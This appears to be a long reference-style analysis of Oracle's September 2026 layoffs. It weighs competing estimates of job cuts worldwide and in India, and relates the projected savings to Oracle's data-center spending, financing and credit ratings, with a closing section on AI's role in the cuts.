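Oracle has not published a total for the September 2026 layoffs. Estimates range from just over 3,000 to 10,000 jobs worldwide, and from 2,000 to 4,000 in India. Most of these figures come from employees, and some date from before the first termination email.

### Notices in US states

State layoff notices are the strongest evidence because the numbers come from Oracle itself. The Washington notice covers 359 jobs, but each state's notices include only people who work in that state, and many layoffs do not require a notice.

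Further notices are likely in California because Oracle cut jobs there in both 2025 rounds. It gave notice to slightly fewer people there than in Washington in August 2025, and to about two and a half times as many in September 2025. If the 2026 ratio is between those two, Oracle would lay off about 320 to 900 people in California in addition to the 359 in Washington, for a total of fewer than 1,300.

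The Washington cuts also allow a rough national estimate. The 359 jobs equal roughly 9 to 11 percent of Oracle's Seattle-area staff, and the same share of its 49,000 US employees would be 4,400 to 5,400 people. However, one state is a poor sample, and the percentage is too high because the 359 jobs include remote employees elsewhere in Washington.

### The estimate of 7,000 to 10,000

The most widely repeated figure for the whole company is 7,000 to 10,000 jobs, or 5 to 7 percent of the workforce at the end of May. It was already circulating two weeks before the emails. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), published on September 1, describes it as an estimate employees were sharing among themselves.

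After the layoffs, The Pioneer cited Moneycontrol for the same range and called it "internal estimates". The earlier article attributes the range to Oracle's staff, although The Pioneer's phrase could suggest a planning figure from management.

In August, Business Insider reported that Oracle had asked managers to identify people whose jobs it could eliminate and wanted a smaller payroll before its second fiscal quarter began on September 1, according to *Oracle layoffs in India today* (Chowdhury, 2026). Oracle had also told teams across the company to reduce their budgets, so the layoffs were not confined to one product or division.

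Even managers did not know the full extent of the plan, according to People Matters' *Oracle may cut up to 10,000 jobs globally*. An employee whose team had to cut 10 percent of its staff did not know whether other teams had the same target. On September 1, Kanchwala's *Oracle To Face Fresh Round Of Layoffs This Month* gave a slightly lower range of 7,000 to 8,000 job cuts, but that was also a forecast.

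### The drop in headcount

According to The Pioneer, Moneycontrol later reported that Oracle's worldwide headcount fell by at least 5,000 to 6,000 over a weekend. This figure is more useful than the forecast because it was apparently measured. The Pioneer does not identify the source of the count, which could be a staff directory, a messaging system or personnel records.

The figure more likely came from the number of active accounts than from the payroll, because employees in Washington remain employed until November 13 and a payroll count taken in September would still include them. The March estimate was also based on active accounts, in that case on Slack, and a screenshot purporting to show the overnight drop circulated at the time, according to StartupTalky's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in 6 AM Email Shock*. Oracle closed some accounts before it sent the September emails, which could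 explain why the number fell before most people had received notice.

Such a count would be too high if Oracle also closed the accounts of contractors or of people who had already resigned, and too low if some dismissed employees still had access. The Pioneer's *Oracle begins fresh round of layoffs, India product engineering teams worst hit* (2026) reports that the cuts began in the United States on September 14 and continued in India, so a weekend count may have missed some or all of the Indian layoffs.

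If it missed all of them, adding the 2,000 to 4,000 jobs estimated for India would bring the total to 7,000 to 10,000, the same as the employees' forecast. The match may be a coincidence, because Oracle could have closed its Indian accounts that weekend too.

### Business Today's count of more than 3,000

The lowest worldwide figure comes from the Indian magazine Business Today, which put the number affected "so far" at more than 3,000, according to The Pioneer. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict the higher estimates.

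A worldwide total of 3,000 is too low to be plausible. If 2,000 to 2,500 of those jobs were in India and 359 in Washington, only about 150 to 650 would be left for the other 49 states and every other country. Layoffs in one more state could account for most of those.

The figure may also have come from another round of layoffs. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts, lists more than 3,000 planned layoffs worldwide for Oracle's September 2025 round, including 404 in Romania. On September 1, 2026, the forecast for layoffs in India alone was also about 3,000. A reporter could easily have mixed up these numbers, though there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

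| Worldwide figure | When it appeared | What it probably is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000–10,000 | September 1, 2026 | Forecast shared by employees | Made before the layoffs |
| At least 5,000–6,000 | September 15, 2026 | Drop in accounts or staff records | May include other departures and leave out India |
| More than 3,000 | September 15, 2026 | Early partial count | Incomplete, with no known method |

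Several September articles also include a figure of 30,000. It refers to employee trackers' totals for earlier cuts, so it is not an estimate of the September round.

### The figures for India

On September 1, The Economic Times reported that Oracle would cut about 3,000 jobs in India, about 10 percent of its staff there. Other outlets repeated the figure with varying certainty. The New Indian Express' *Oracle layoffs, Microsoft PIPs* (2026) reported that Oracle could cut about 3,000 jobs, and The Week (2026) gave "up to 3,000" as an industry estimate and called the scale unclear. Chowdhury wrote that Oracle "is cutting" around 3,000 employees, as if the layoffs had already begun.

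Kanchwala forecast that day that Oracle would cut 2,000 to 3,000 jobs in India, but Moneycontrol's sources could not say how many of the worldwide cuts would be there.

The emails to employees in India arrived two weeks later, on Tuesday, September 15. One employee wrote on LinkedIn that the message had come at 6:50 a.m., still Monday evening on the US East Coast. That afternoon, The New Indian Express' *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026) put the number of layoffs in India at 2,000 to 2,500, citing former and current employees. Other employees told the newspaper that it could be 3,000 to 4,000 "during the current job cut cycle".

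On October 12, Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* reported that as many as 3,000 of the people affected by Oracle's second round of layoffs that year might be in India.

| Date in 2026 | Estimated job cuts in India | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | about 3,000 | The Economic Times, before the emails |
| September 1 | 2,000–3,000 | Forecast reported by Kanchwala |
| September 15 | 2,000–2,500 | Former and current employees |
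| September 15 | 3,000–4,000 | Some other employees |
| October 12 | as many as 3,000 | Free Press Journal |

### One round or two

These figures almost certainly describe a single round of layoffs, so adding them together to get 8,000 or more jobs cut in India within six weeks would count the same cuts more than once.

The September 1 reports were forecasts. Outlook Business named both September 1 and September 15 as possible dates, and Tech Times UK reported that employees waiting for emails on September 1 did not receive any. The emails went out on September 14 and 15. A separate round of 3,000 layoffs in India two weeks earlier would have produced similar social media posts and termination emails, but the September 1 articles do not describe any.

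The October article in Free Press Journal also fits the September round. It opens with an email arriving at 6 a.m. and dates Oracle's first-quarter results to "this month", although Oracle released them in September. The newspaper probably wrote most of the text in September or reused it from an earlier article. The article also calls these layoffs the second round of the year, after March, while a new round in October would have been the third.

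Smaller layoffs may still have taken place before September 14. A Reddit user who lost his job in India wrote that dismissals had been going on for a month. If he is right, the higher estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 might cover the whole "cycle", and the lower one only the latest emails. The reports do not explain the difference, and employees could also just have guessed differently.

All the estimates made after the emails went out fall between 2,000 and 4,000 job cuts. The lower half of that range has somewhat better support because the newspaper used it as its main figure, but none of the estimates is based on a document from Oracle.

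### How many employees Oracle has left in India

Oracle had about 27,000 employees in India after the September cuts, down from nearly 50,000 at one time, according to industry estimates in Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again*. The 27,000 figure may have been calculated by subtracting 3,000 layoffs from the 30,000 employees that other outlets reported on September 1, in which case it does not help confirm either estimate.

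The number of people Oracle employed in India before the layoffs is also uncertain. When Oracle laid off staff in March 2026, Rediff's *Oracle Layoffs*, a story from the news agency PTI, put its Indian workforce at about 30,000, including the people who had just lost their jobs. Two days later, Rediff's *What Oracle Layoffs Signal For Techies* (2026) put it at 50,000.

The PTI report also gave the widely repeated figure of 12,000 layoffs in India that March, which came from two affected employees, one of them in human resources. Company sources put the number much lower, at 2,500 to 3,000, according to Rediff. These estimates do not fit together well:

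- 30,000 employees − 12,000 layoffs = 18,000, far below the 30,000 reported in September.
- 50,000 employees − 12,000 layoffs = 38,000, so another 8,000 people would have had to leave by September.
- 30,000 employees − 3,000 layoffs = 27,000, which is close to the September figure if Oracle then hired some people or the estimates are rounded.

Judging by Oracle's annual report, the company probably cut fewer than 12,000 jobs in India in March. Its workforce outside the United States fell by 12,000 in fiscal 2026. If India alone had lost 12,000 people in March, and they were off the payroll by the end of May, hiring would have had to offset all the other departures abroad over the whole year. That is possible but would be surprising, because Oracle was also cutting jobs in countries such as Canada, Mexico and Romania.

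Former employees told The New Indian Express that many people were also resigning because they feared a layoff, and one claimed that Oracle wanted to hire more contract staff.

### Which teams lost jobs in India

Moneycontrol's sources said product engineering teams lost the most jobs in India, while support and consulting lost fewer. The Pioneer reports that some senior employees on the global teams of Oracle Financial Services Software also lost their jobs, but that company's Indian arm had no layoffs in this round.

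According to Free Press Journal, The Economic Times found that jobs in support, administration of older databases and back-office cloud work were more exposed to layoffs than those in specialized AI or product development.

Both accounts could be true if one refers to the number of jobs cut and the other to the share of each group cut. For example, if a product engineering group of 10,000 people lost 10 percent of its staff and a support group of 2,000 lost 20 percent, engineering would lose 1,000 people and support 400, but each support employee would be twice as likely to lose their job. The Economic Times may also have described several rounds of layoffs together, while Moneycontrol described only the latest one.

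### The withdrawn graduate offers

The Pioneer's September articles also mention that Oracle had withdrawn job offers to graduates of Indian universities. Oracle revoked the offers in May 2026 at several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and National Institutes of Technology (NITs), which are among the country's leading engineering colleges, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle has reportedly revoked dozens of job offers*. Placement officials and campus sources said Oracle had made 25 to 35 offers for full-time jobs and internships across these campuses.

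That month, Business Today (2026) cited a student at NIT Warangal who wrote that Oracle had attributed the decision to restructuring and changes in its hiring capacity. The students were not yet employees, so their offers do not belong in a count of layoffs. The offers do show that Oracle was limiting recruitment in India as well as dismissing staff, but they numbered only a few dozen, compared with the thousands of jobs it cut.

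### Severance and labor law in India

The Pioneer repeats the severance formula that Business Insider reported for the American layoffs, which may not apply to employees in India.

The terms from March are a better guide. Oracle offered Indian employees 15 days' salary for each year of service, a month's pay for the notice period, wages owed up to the termination date and payment for unused leave, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month*. Those who qualified would also get a gratuity, a lump sum that Indian law generally provides after five years of service. After eight years, the severance alone would be

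8 years × 15 days = 120 days of salary.

An American employee with the same service would get 11 or 12 weeks (77 or 84 days). So the Indian formula pays more relative to salary, though Indian salaries are generally lower.

Much of the Indian package matches what the law already requires for some employees. Under the Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025, a "worker" with at least a year of continuous service is entitled to a month's written notice or a month's wages instead, plus 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. The employer must also notify the government. Large factories, mines and plantations need the government's permission before cutting jobs, but software offices do not.

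Many Oracle employees may not count as workers under the code. It excludes people in mainly managerial or administrative jobs, as well as supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, a low salary for the software industry. It includes skilled and technical work, so a programmer who supervises no one has a stronger claim to be covered than an engineering manager. In a dispute, a person's actual duties matter more than their job title. Employees outside the code have to rely on their contracts and on state laws for shops and commercial establishments.

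In March, Oracle offered the severance package only to employees who resigned "voluntarily and amicably", according to The Wire's *Oracle Fires 12,000 Employees in India*. The code's rules on job cuts do not cover voluntary departures, so an employee who signed a resignation could find it harder to challenge the dismissal later. If Oracle did the same in September, it could also record some departures as resignations, which would make any official count of layoffs in India too low.

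The All India IT and ITES Employees' Union had accused Oracle of using restructuring to justify the earlier job cuts while the company's quarterly results were strong.

### The restructuring plan

Oracle's budget for the layoffs offers another way to estimate their size. Its "2026 Restructuring Plan" sets out the expected cost of severance, contract terminations and other expenses of closing or reorganizing parts of the business. Oracle then records these expenses over several quarters.

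Oracle's restructuring plan originally had a limit of $1.6 billion, mainly for severance, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle added $500 million in March 2026, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. By August it had spent most of the larger budget. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* relayed a report that another round was coming.

On September 11, three days before the emails, Oracle disclosed that it had again raised the cost ceiling of its restructuring plan, by about $700 million to $2.8 billion. Management had added the new measures after August 31, according to 界面's Chinese-language report *甲骨文重组计划成本上限增至28亿美元，将进一步推进AI应用* (2026). The timing strongly suggests at least part of the money was for the September layoffs.

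| End of quarter | Restructuring expenses since June 1, 2025 | Latest limit disclosed with or before those results |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2025 | $826 million | $1.6 billion |
| February 28, 2026 | $982 million | $2.1 billion |
| May 31, 2026 | $1.78 billion | $2.1 billion |
| August 31, 2026 | about $1.95 billion | $2.8 billion |

The last total includes about $167 million for June through August, according to *甲骨文披露2026财年重组计划成本上限增至约28亿美元，称重组旨在提升运营效率、整合AI* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts* puts the amount already recorded at about $2.1 billion, but that appears to be the plan's old cost limit.

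### A rough estimate from the budget

The following estimate is this reference's own, not Oracle's or an analyst's. It divides the restructuring expenses for fiscal 2026 by the net fall in headcount of 21,000, and then applies the same cost per job to the new money:

$1.78 billion ÷ 21,000 jobs ≈ $85,000 per job

$700 million ÷ $85,000 per job ≈ 8,200 jobs.

The calculation gives about 8,000 job cuts, which is within the employees' range of 7,000 to 10,000 and does not depend on their guesses. It supports that range only weakly, because changing any of several assumptions moves the result by thousands.

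The net fall in headcount also reflects resignations and hiring, so it doesn't measure layoffs alone. The new $700 million equals 39 percent of the fiscal 2026 expenses, so the method's estimate is 39 percent of that year's layoffs. If Oracle laid off 14,000 people in fiscal 2026 and the rest of the decline came from resignations, the estimate would be about 5,500. If it laid off 24,000 and replaced some of them, the estimate would be about 9,400.

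The cost per job, $85,000, also looks high. An American employee with eight years of service and a salary of $130,000 would receive about $30,000 in severance, just over a third of that amount. Some of the difference may come from wages during notice periods, more expensive dismissals in other countries, or costs unrelated to severance. Oracle expected about 40 percent of the $2.1 billion plan to fall into an "other" category. That category combines severance for staff outside Oracle's main business segments with certain other costs, so its size does not show how much went to severance.

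Those other costs would not distort the estimate if they took up the same share of the new money as before. But if Oracle had already paid for most of its contract terminations, more of the $700 million would be left for severance. At $50,000 per job, the full $700 million would cover 14,000 layoffs.

Dismissing an engineer in India usually costs less than dismissing one with the same length of service in the United States, because Indian salaries are lower. The same money would therefore cover more jobs if the round included a larger share of Indian employees than the fiscal 2026 cuts did, and fewer if it were concentrated in the United States.

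The $700 million may not match the cost of the September round exactly, either. Oracle had about $150 million left under the old limit, enough for nearly 1,800 more layoffs at $85,000 each. It could also spend part of the new money on the voluntary departures it offered US employees in October, or on later cuts, leaving less for the September layoffs.

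## What the cuts save and what the data centers cost

The September 2026 layoffs will probably save Oracle between $0.3 billion and $1.5 billion a year. That is less than 2 percent of the $90 billion to $95 billion of capital expenditure the company plans for fiscal 2027. The savings are more significant relative to Oracle's profits, its interest payments and the limits set by credit rating agencies.

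### The claim that layoffs pay for data centers

News reports have often presented Oracle as trading payroll for data centers. On the day of the September emails, IANS's *Oracle begins fresh layoff round as AI infrastructure spending soars* (2026) described Oracle as reducing payroll costs while committing tens of billions of dollars to data centers. In June, The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) included Oracle among companies "converting payroll into data centre spending".

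Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, wrote after the March round that Oracle was choosing graphics processors over people. It also suggested another explanation, that Oracle was reducing its staff to a more normal size after buying Cerner. SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) rejects the idea that Oracle is trading staff for processors, and starts from the company's cash flow statement.

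Oracle could have cut jobs because it was short of cash, even if the savings cover very little of the cost of building data centers. Oracle's motive and the size of the savings therefore need separate evidence.

### How Oracle pays for its data centers

Customers sign contracts for computing power, often for several years. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, $209 billion more than a year earlier, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). OpenAI accounts for almost half of the contracts.

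Oracle has to provide buildings, electricity and processors before earning most of that revenue. It leases many of the buildings, and by June it had signed about $260 billion in data center leases, as Ranganathan reported in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, while customer contracts last five years at most. If demand for AI computing has fallen by the time the customer contracts end, Oracle will still owe rent on the buildings.

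Some customers pay for the processors in advance or buy them and supply them to Oracle. In its June results, Oracle (2026) put the total value of these arrangements at $75 billion and said they substantially reduced the amount it had to raise.

Lenders and shareholders provide most of the rest. In fiscal 2026, Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, about twice its negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion. It also repaid older debt, paid dividends and added about $20 billion to its cash balance.

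### Cash flow from June to August 2026

Oracle (2026) published its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 on September 10, four days before the layoffs. Its capital expenditure had more than tripled in a year.

| Billions of dollars | June–August 2025 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| – of which early customer prepayments | 0 | 11.4 |
| Capital expenditure | 8.5 | 28.5 |
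| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| Net proceeds from selling new shares | 0 | 19.9 |

The prepayments make the quarter look better than the underlying business. Customers paid so far ahead that accounting rules treat the money partly as a loan to Oracle, which now owes them computing power. Without the prepayments, free cash flow would have been

$23.1 billion − $11.4 billion − $28.5 billion = −$16.8 billion.

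Oracle covered the gap by selling about 141 million new shares on the stock market, for $20 billion before costs. After repaying $4.2 billion of debt and paying $1.6 billion in dividends, it ended the quarter with $7.6 billion more cash than it started with. So Oracle was not about to run out of money when it sent the termination emails, although it still planned to spend more than $60 billion in the remaining nine months of the fiscal year.

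Spending is forecast to rise from $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 to between $90 billion and $95 billion in fiscal 2027. The Next Web reported in June that Oracle expects customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of the 2027 total, leaving the company to cover about $70 billion.

### What the earlier cuts have saved

The same results give a first measure of the savings from the layoffs before September. Spending on sales, research and services fell, even though Oracle's revenue grew by 30 percent.

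| Millions of dollars | June–August 2025 | June–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 2,063 | 1,811 | −252 |
| Research and development | 2,491 | 2,401 | −90 |
| Services | 1,099 | 1,052 | −47 |
| **Total of these costs** | **5,653** | **5,264** | **−389** |
| Interest | 923 | 1,428 | +505 |
| Depreciation | 1,351 | 3,156 | +1,805 |

If the difference stays the same all year, Oracle will save

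4 × $389 million ≈ $1.6 billion.

These departments had 16,000 fewer employees at the end of May than a year earlier, so the saving is about $97,000 per job. This figure is approximate because sales costs include advertising and travel as well as pay, and raises for the remaining staff would hide part of the savings.

The total also leaves out the people who run Oracle's cloud. Their pay is counted under "cloud and software," where costs rose 77 percent as new data centers opened, so any savings on staff don't show. If the other 5,000 jobs that disappeared in fiscal 2026 each saved the same $97,000, the full reduction of 21,000 would save about $2 billion a year.

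The cost of the expansion already exceeds these savings. Oracle's quarterly interest expense rose by $505 million, more than the $389 million it saved in the three departments. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over the years Oracle uses them, rose by more than four times the savings. It reduces profit but does not take cash out of the company in the same quarter.

### What the September cuts may save

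Any estimate of the savings from September's layoffs depends on assumptions about how many jobs Oracle cut and what each one cost. The estimate below assumes 3,000 to 10,000 jobs, close to the full range of published estimates. Official notices account for 800 of them, 359 in Washington and 441 in California, according to SmarterArticles.

It also assumes that jobs cost Oracle an average of $100,000 to $150,000 each per year across countries, including benefits and payroll taxes. If a job cost $200,000 in the United States and $50,000 in India, for example, a round split evenly between them would average $125,000. The $97,000 from the earlier cuts suggests the lower end is more realistic, unless the September round included higher-paid staff.

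| Annual savings | $100,000 per job | $125,000 per job | $150,000 per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 jobs | $0.30 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 7,000 jobs | $0.70 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 10,000 jobs | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.50 billion |

The savings would be between 0.3 and 1.7 percent of planned capital expenditure. If customers repay as much as Oracle expects, $70 billion of that expenditure would remain, and the highest savings estimate would be just over 2 percent of it. Oracle's capital expenditure averaged $310 million a day from June through August, so a full year of savings would pay for one to five days of spending at that rate.

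Even much larger layoffs would cover only a fraction of the planned spending. If all 141,000 people Oracle employed in May cost $150,000 each, its entire payroll would be about $21 billion, less than a quarter of that spending. Oracle spent $10.3 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, and closing the department would pay for about five weeks of construction and equipment at the rate Oracle spent over the summer.

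The September cuts may save Oracle almost nothing in fiscal 2027 after severance and other one-time costs. At roughly $85,000 in restructuring expenses per job, Oracle needs seven to ten months to recover the cost of a layoff. Only eight and a half months of the fiscal year remained on September 14, and laid-off employees in Washington were to stay on the payroll until mid-November.

The savings continue in later years, while Oracle expects its construction spending to fall. But five years of savings at the highest estimate would total $7.5 billion, about 8 percent of one year's planned capital expenditure.

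Oracle had other ways to free up as much cash as the September layoffs save. It paid $1.6 billion in dividends in a single quarter, slightly more than the highest estimate of the layoffs' annual savings.

### TD Cowen's higher estimate

TD Cowen expected much larger savings from the layoffs it forecast in February 2026. It estimated that up to 30,000 job cuts could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow, as Capacity reported.

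Saving $8 billion to $10 billion a year from 30,000 layoffs would mean saving $267,000 to $333,000 per job, about three times what the results for June to August suggest. The estimate is easier to explain as a total over several years. At $125,000 per job, the layoffs would save $3.75 billion a year and reach that total in two to three years.

TD Cowen also estimated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI would require $156 billion in capital spending. Even the savings the bank estimated would cover only 5 to 6 percent of that, and it suggested that Oracle could sell Cerner to raise more.

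### Why the savings may still matter

The best evidence that a cash shortage influenced the layoffs is still Bloomberg's report from before the March round. In *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, Ford (2026) linked the cuts to Oracle's efforts to manage its cash flow and added that they would include jobs Oracle expected to need less because of AI. The cloud unit had also frozen hiring.

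Around the same time, TD Cowen found that several US banks and equity investors were reluctant to finance data center projects linked to Oracle, according to Quinn in *Oracle Eyes Mass Layoffs to Fund Data Centre Push*. The Next Web wrote in March that banks had reportedly raised the cost of loans for some projects or withdrawn from them. Curry (2026), in *Oracle Slashes Thousands of Jobs While Doubling Down on AI Expansion*, saw the March layoffs as an attempt to ease investors' concerns. These reports predate the September round, but Oracle still needed outside money at that point.

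Lower payroll costs also raise profit. Oracle's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 42 percent from June through August, the same as a year earlier. This measure excludes share-based pay, restructuring and some other costs. Without the $389 million reduction in sales, research and services costs, the margin would have been about 40 percent. In June, Oracle gave "operating efficiency actions" as one reason for its higher operating income.

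The September cuts could add more. After tax at about 17 percent, $1.5 billion in savings spread over 3 billion shares would come to

$1.5 billion × 0.83 ÷ 3 billion shares ≈ $0.42 per share.

That is 5 percent of the $8.10 per share Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2027, though the layoffs came too late to have a full year's effect. Savings at the lowest estimate would add about 1 percent. Higher earnings can support the share price, which matters because Oracle is selling new shares.

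Oracle could also use the annual savings to pay interest. At 8 percent, $1.5 billion a year would cover the interest on almost $19 billion of debt, and $0.3 billion would cover it on almost $4 billion. This is the most favorable way to connect the layoffs to the data centers, but Oracle would still have to repay the principal.

The savings could matter most for Oracle's credit rating. Agencies compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, which is its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. By Ranganathan's calculation, Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which implies earnings of roughly $30 billion on that measure. The highest savings estimate would lower the ratio to 4.1:

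$129.5 billion ÷ ($30.1 billion + $1.5 billion) ≈ 4.1.

The lowest estimate would hardly change the ratio. S&P Global Ratings, which uses its own method, put the ratio at 3.6 in May. Its analyst Andrew Chang expected a peak of 4.4 within two fiscal years and said S&P could downgrade Oracle if the ratio stayed above 4.5. The expected peak is only 0.1 below that threshold, so even a fairly small saving could help. But Oracle's EBITDA should be larger by then, so the same saving would lower the ratio less, and S&P may already have included lower staff costs in its forecast.

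### Rating agencies

On July 9, 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, its lowest investment grade. Bonds rated below that are called junk, and some investors aren't allowed to hold them. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that S&P linked the downgrade directly to Oracle's AI spending and that the company's cash deficit was widening to $42 billion. Even the highest estimate of savings from the September layoffs is less than 4 percent of that deficit.

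S&P was also uneasy about how quickly Oracle's plans changed. After talking to the company, it raised its forecast of Oracle's fiscal 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion. The $35 billion increase is more than 20 times the most the September layoffs are likely to save in a year.

Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, quotes S&P calling Oracle a "show me" story. S&P kept Oracle at investment grade because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, doubts that the rating is consistent with S&P's other forecasts. S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412 percent and its interest costs by 271 percent between 2022 and 2028. For both to happen, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter while the company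 became a riskier borrower.

Accounting could explain part of that difference, because companies add some of the interest on unfinished buildings to the cost of construction. But the rates Oracle has had to pay since then strengthen Koharki's objection.

| Agency | Rating in November 2026 | Steps above junk | Warning level for debt relative to EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | 1 | Sustained ratio above 4.5 |
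| Moody's | Baa2, negative outlook | 2 | Expected a temporary ratio near 5 |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Sustained ratio above 3.5, or 4 with rents included |

The agencies calculate the ratio differently, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable. The ratings are those expected for Oracle's November bonds, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported that Moody's kept its negative outlook that month, which means a downgrade remained possible.

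A further downgrade could raise Oracle's costs outside the bond market too. The terms of a $10 billion credit line and of $14 billion in debt for a data center campus in Michigan depend on Oracle's rating, according to Ranganathan. Oracle has also warned that a lower rating could affect its data center leases.

### Investors and lenders

Shareholders have reacted strongly to Oracle's growth and cash forecasts. In March 2026, its shares rose nearly 10 percent after it published quarterly results, even though free cash flow over the previous year was minus $24.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle disclosed the scale of its leases in June, and by early August its shares had lost half their June value.

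Investors and analysts disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Brown of Neuberger Berman, which holds Oracle bonds, told Ranganathan that the company had the most strained balance sheet in its sector but would protect its investment-grade rating. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommended selling the shares, doubted that the data centers would open on time and earn the expected profits. North Carolina's treasurer, Brad Briner, pointed out that bondholders bear the risk if Ellison's bet fails but gain less than shareholders if it succeeds.

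Oracle's shares rose nearly 8 percent in after-hours trading on September 10, according to AllMind's *Oracle’s quarterly revenue beats estimates as AI boom drives cloud demand*. The rise followed better-than-expected revenue and contract figures and came before the layoffs, so it was not a response to them.

Oracle's next large share-price rise came on October 28, when it presented its plans to investors in Las Vegas and the shares closed 10.7 percent higher. Oracle expected capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when the market had expected it to be negative. It also promised to raise no more than an additional $20 billion through fiscal 2030, not counting shares it had already sold or the refinancing of old debt. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, questioned these figures.

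Five days later, Oracle set out to raise the whole $20 billion, half in shares and half in bonds, as Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reported. Its shares fell 3.5 percent before the market opened. In June, Oracle had not expected to issue more debt in 2026.

The terms were expensive. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that Oracle sold the new shares at $116, or 11.2 percent below the last closing price, and that the bonds pay between 7 and 8.65 percent interest. The discount on 86.2 million shares comes to

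86.2 million × ($130.67 − $116) ≈ $1.3 billion.

This one-time discount is close to the highest estimate of a year's savings from the September layoffs. Interest on the $10 billion of bonds will cost between $700 million and $865 million a year, about as much as 7,000 layoffs would save at $100,000 to $125,000 per job.

Oracle used its whole allowance at once, so it can't raise more outside money through fiscal 2030 without breaking its promise, except to refinance old debt. If construction costs more than planned, it will have to rely on its own cash, customer prepayments or further savings. A 5 percent overrun on $95 billion would be $4.75 billion, more than three times the highest savings estimate, so layoffs on the scale of September's could not cover it.

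The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default, through credit default swaps, has continued to rise since the layoffs. At the summer's peak, protecting $10 million of Oracle debt for five years cost about $215,000 a year, compared with about $80,000 for similar companies. By November 12 it cost about $300,000, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*. Dubitsky, a longtime critic of Oracle's credit ratings, also points to an $18 billion loan for a data center in New Mexico that was trading at 90 cents on the dollar. Oracle's new borrowing and doubts about OpenAI may explain much of the increase, but lenders were clearly more worried two months after the layoffs than before them.

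## Whether AI took over the work

Oracle told investors in 2026 that AI had led to some of its job cuts, but it has not said how many. AI coding tools probably explain part of the decline in software development jobs, but not why sales and marketing lost an even larger share of its staff. Oracle has described most of its restructuring as serving its cloud business.

### What Oracle wrote in its filings

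In its June 2026 annual report, Oracle wrote that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The sentence appears in the report's section on risks to the business, in a passage about how disruptive restructurings can be.

Oracle first lists its usual reasons for changing its workforce: changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions and "other internal and external considerations". It then uses "In addition" to introduce AI as a further cause. It does not give a number of jobs, a department or a date.

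Oracle put the sentence partly in the past tense, which is good evidence that some people lost their jobs because of AI. But the sentence would be true whether the number was 50 or 10,000, and companies have good reason to mention even small risks in this part of the report because shareholders may sue over ones they leave out.

Elsewhere in the report, Oracle says most of the restructuring measures supported its continued emphasis on developing, selling and delivering cloud products. It says it also reinvested some of the savings in "resources and geographies" better suited to that business, including the development of OCI.

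Oracle's description of the restructuring plan includes "the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions", according to Parameter, a financial news site. SmarterArticles reports that Oracle used almost the same words in its quarterly report of September 11, in the note that disclosed the extra $700 million for restructuring. That is the closest written link between AI and the layoffs three days later. But Oracle named AI as only one way of becoming more efficient, and did not identify the functions.

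News outlets interpreted the annual report differently. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, reported that Oracle had explicitly cited AI as the cause of job losses. Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026), a Reuters story, called the restructuring "partly driven" by AI and included Oracle's other reasons. This account is closer to what the company wrote.

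### What executives said about AI coding tools

Oracle had been more specific in its March quarterly results, published three weeks before that month's layoffs. Oracle (2026) said AI had become so efficient at writing code that the company was reorganizing its product development staff into smaller groups. It said the technology let it build more software "in less time with fewer people".

Joint chief executive Mike Sicilia made the same point to investors that day. He cited three customer experience applications that small engineering teams had built with AI's help, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Oracle used one of them to launch its new website. Ellison added that the company's coding tools let it build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to automate whole healthcare and financial systems, as CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings* reports.

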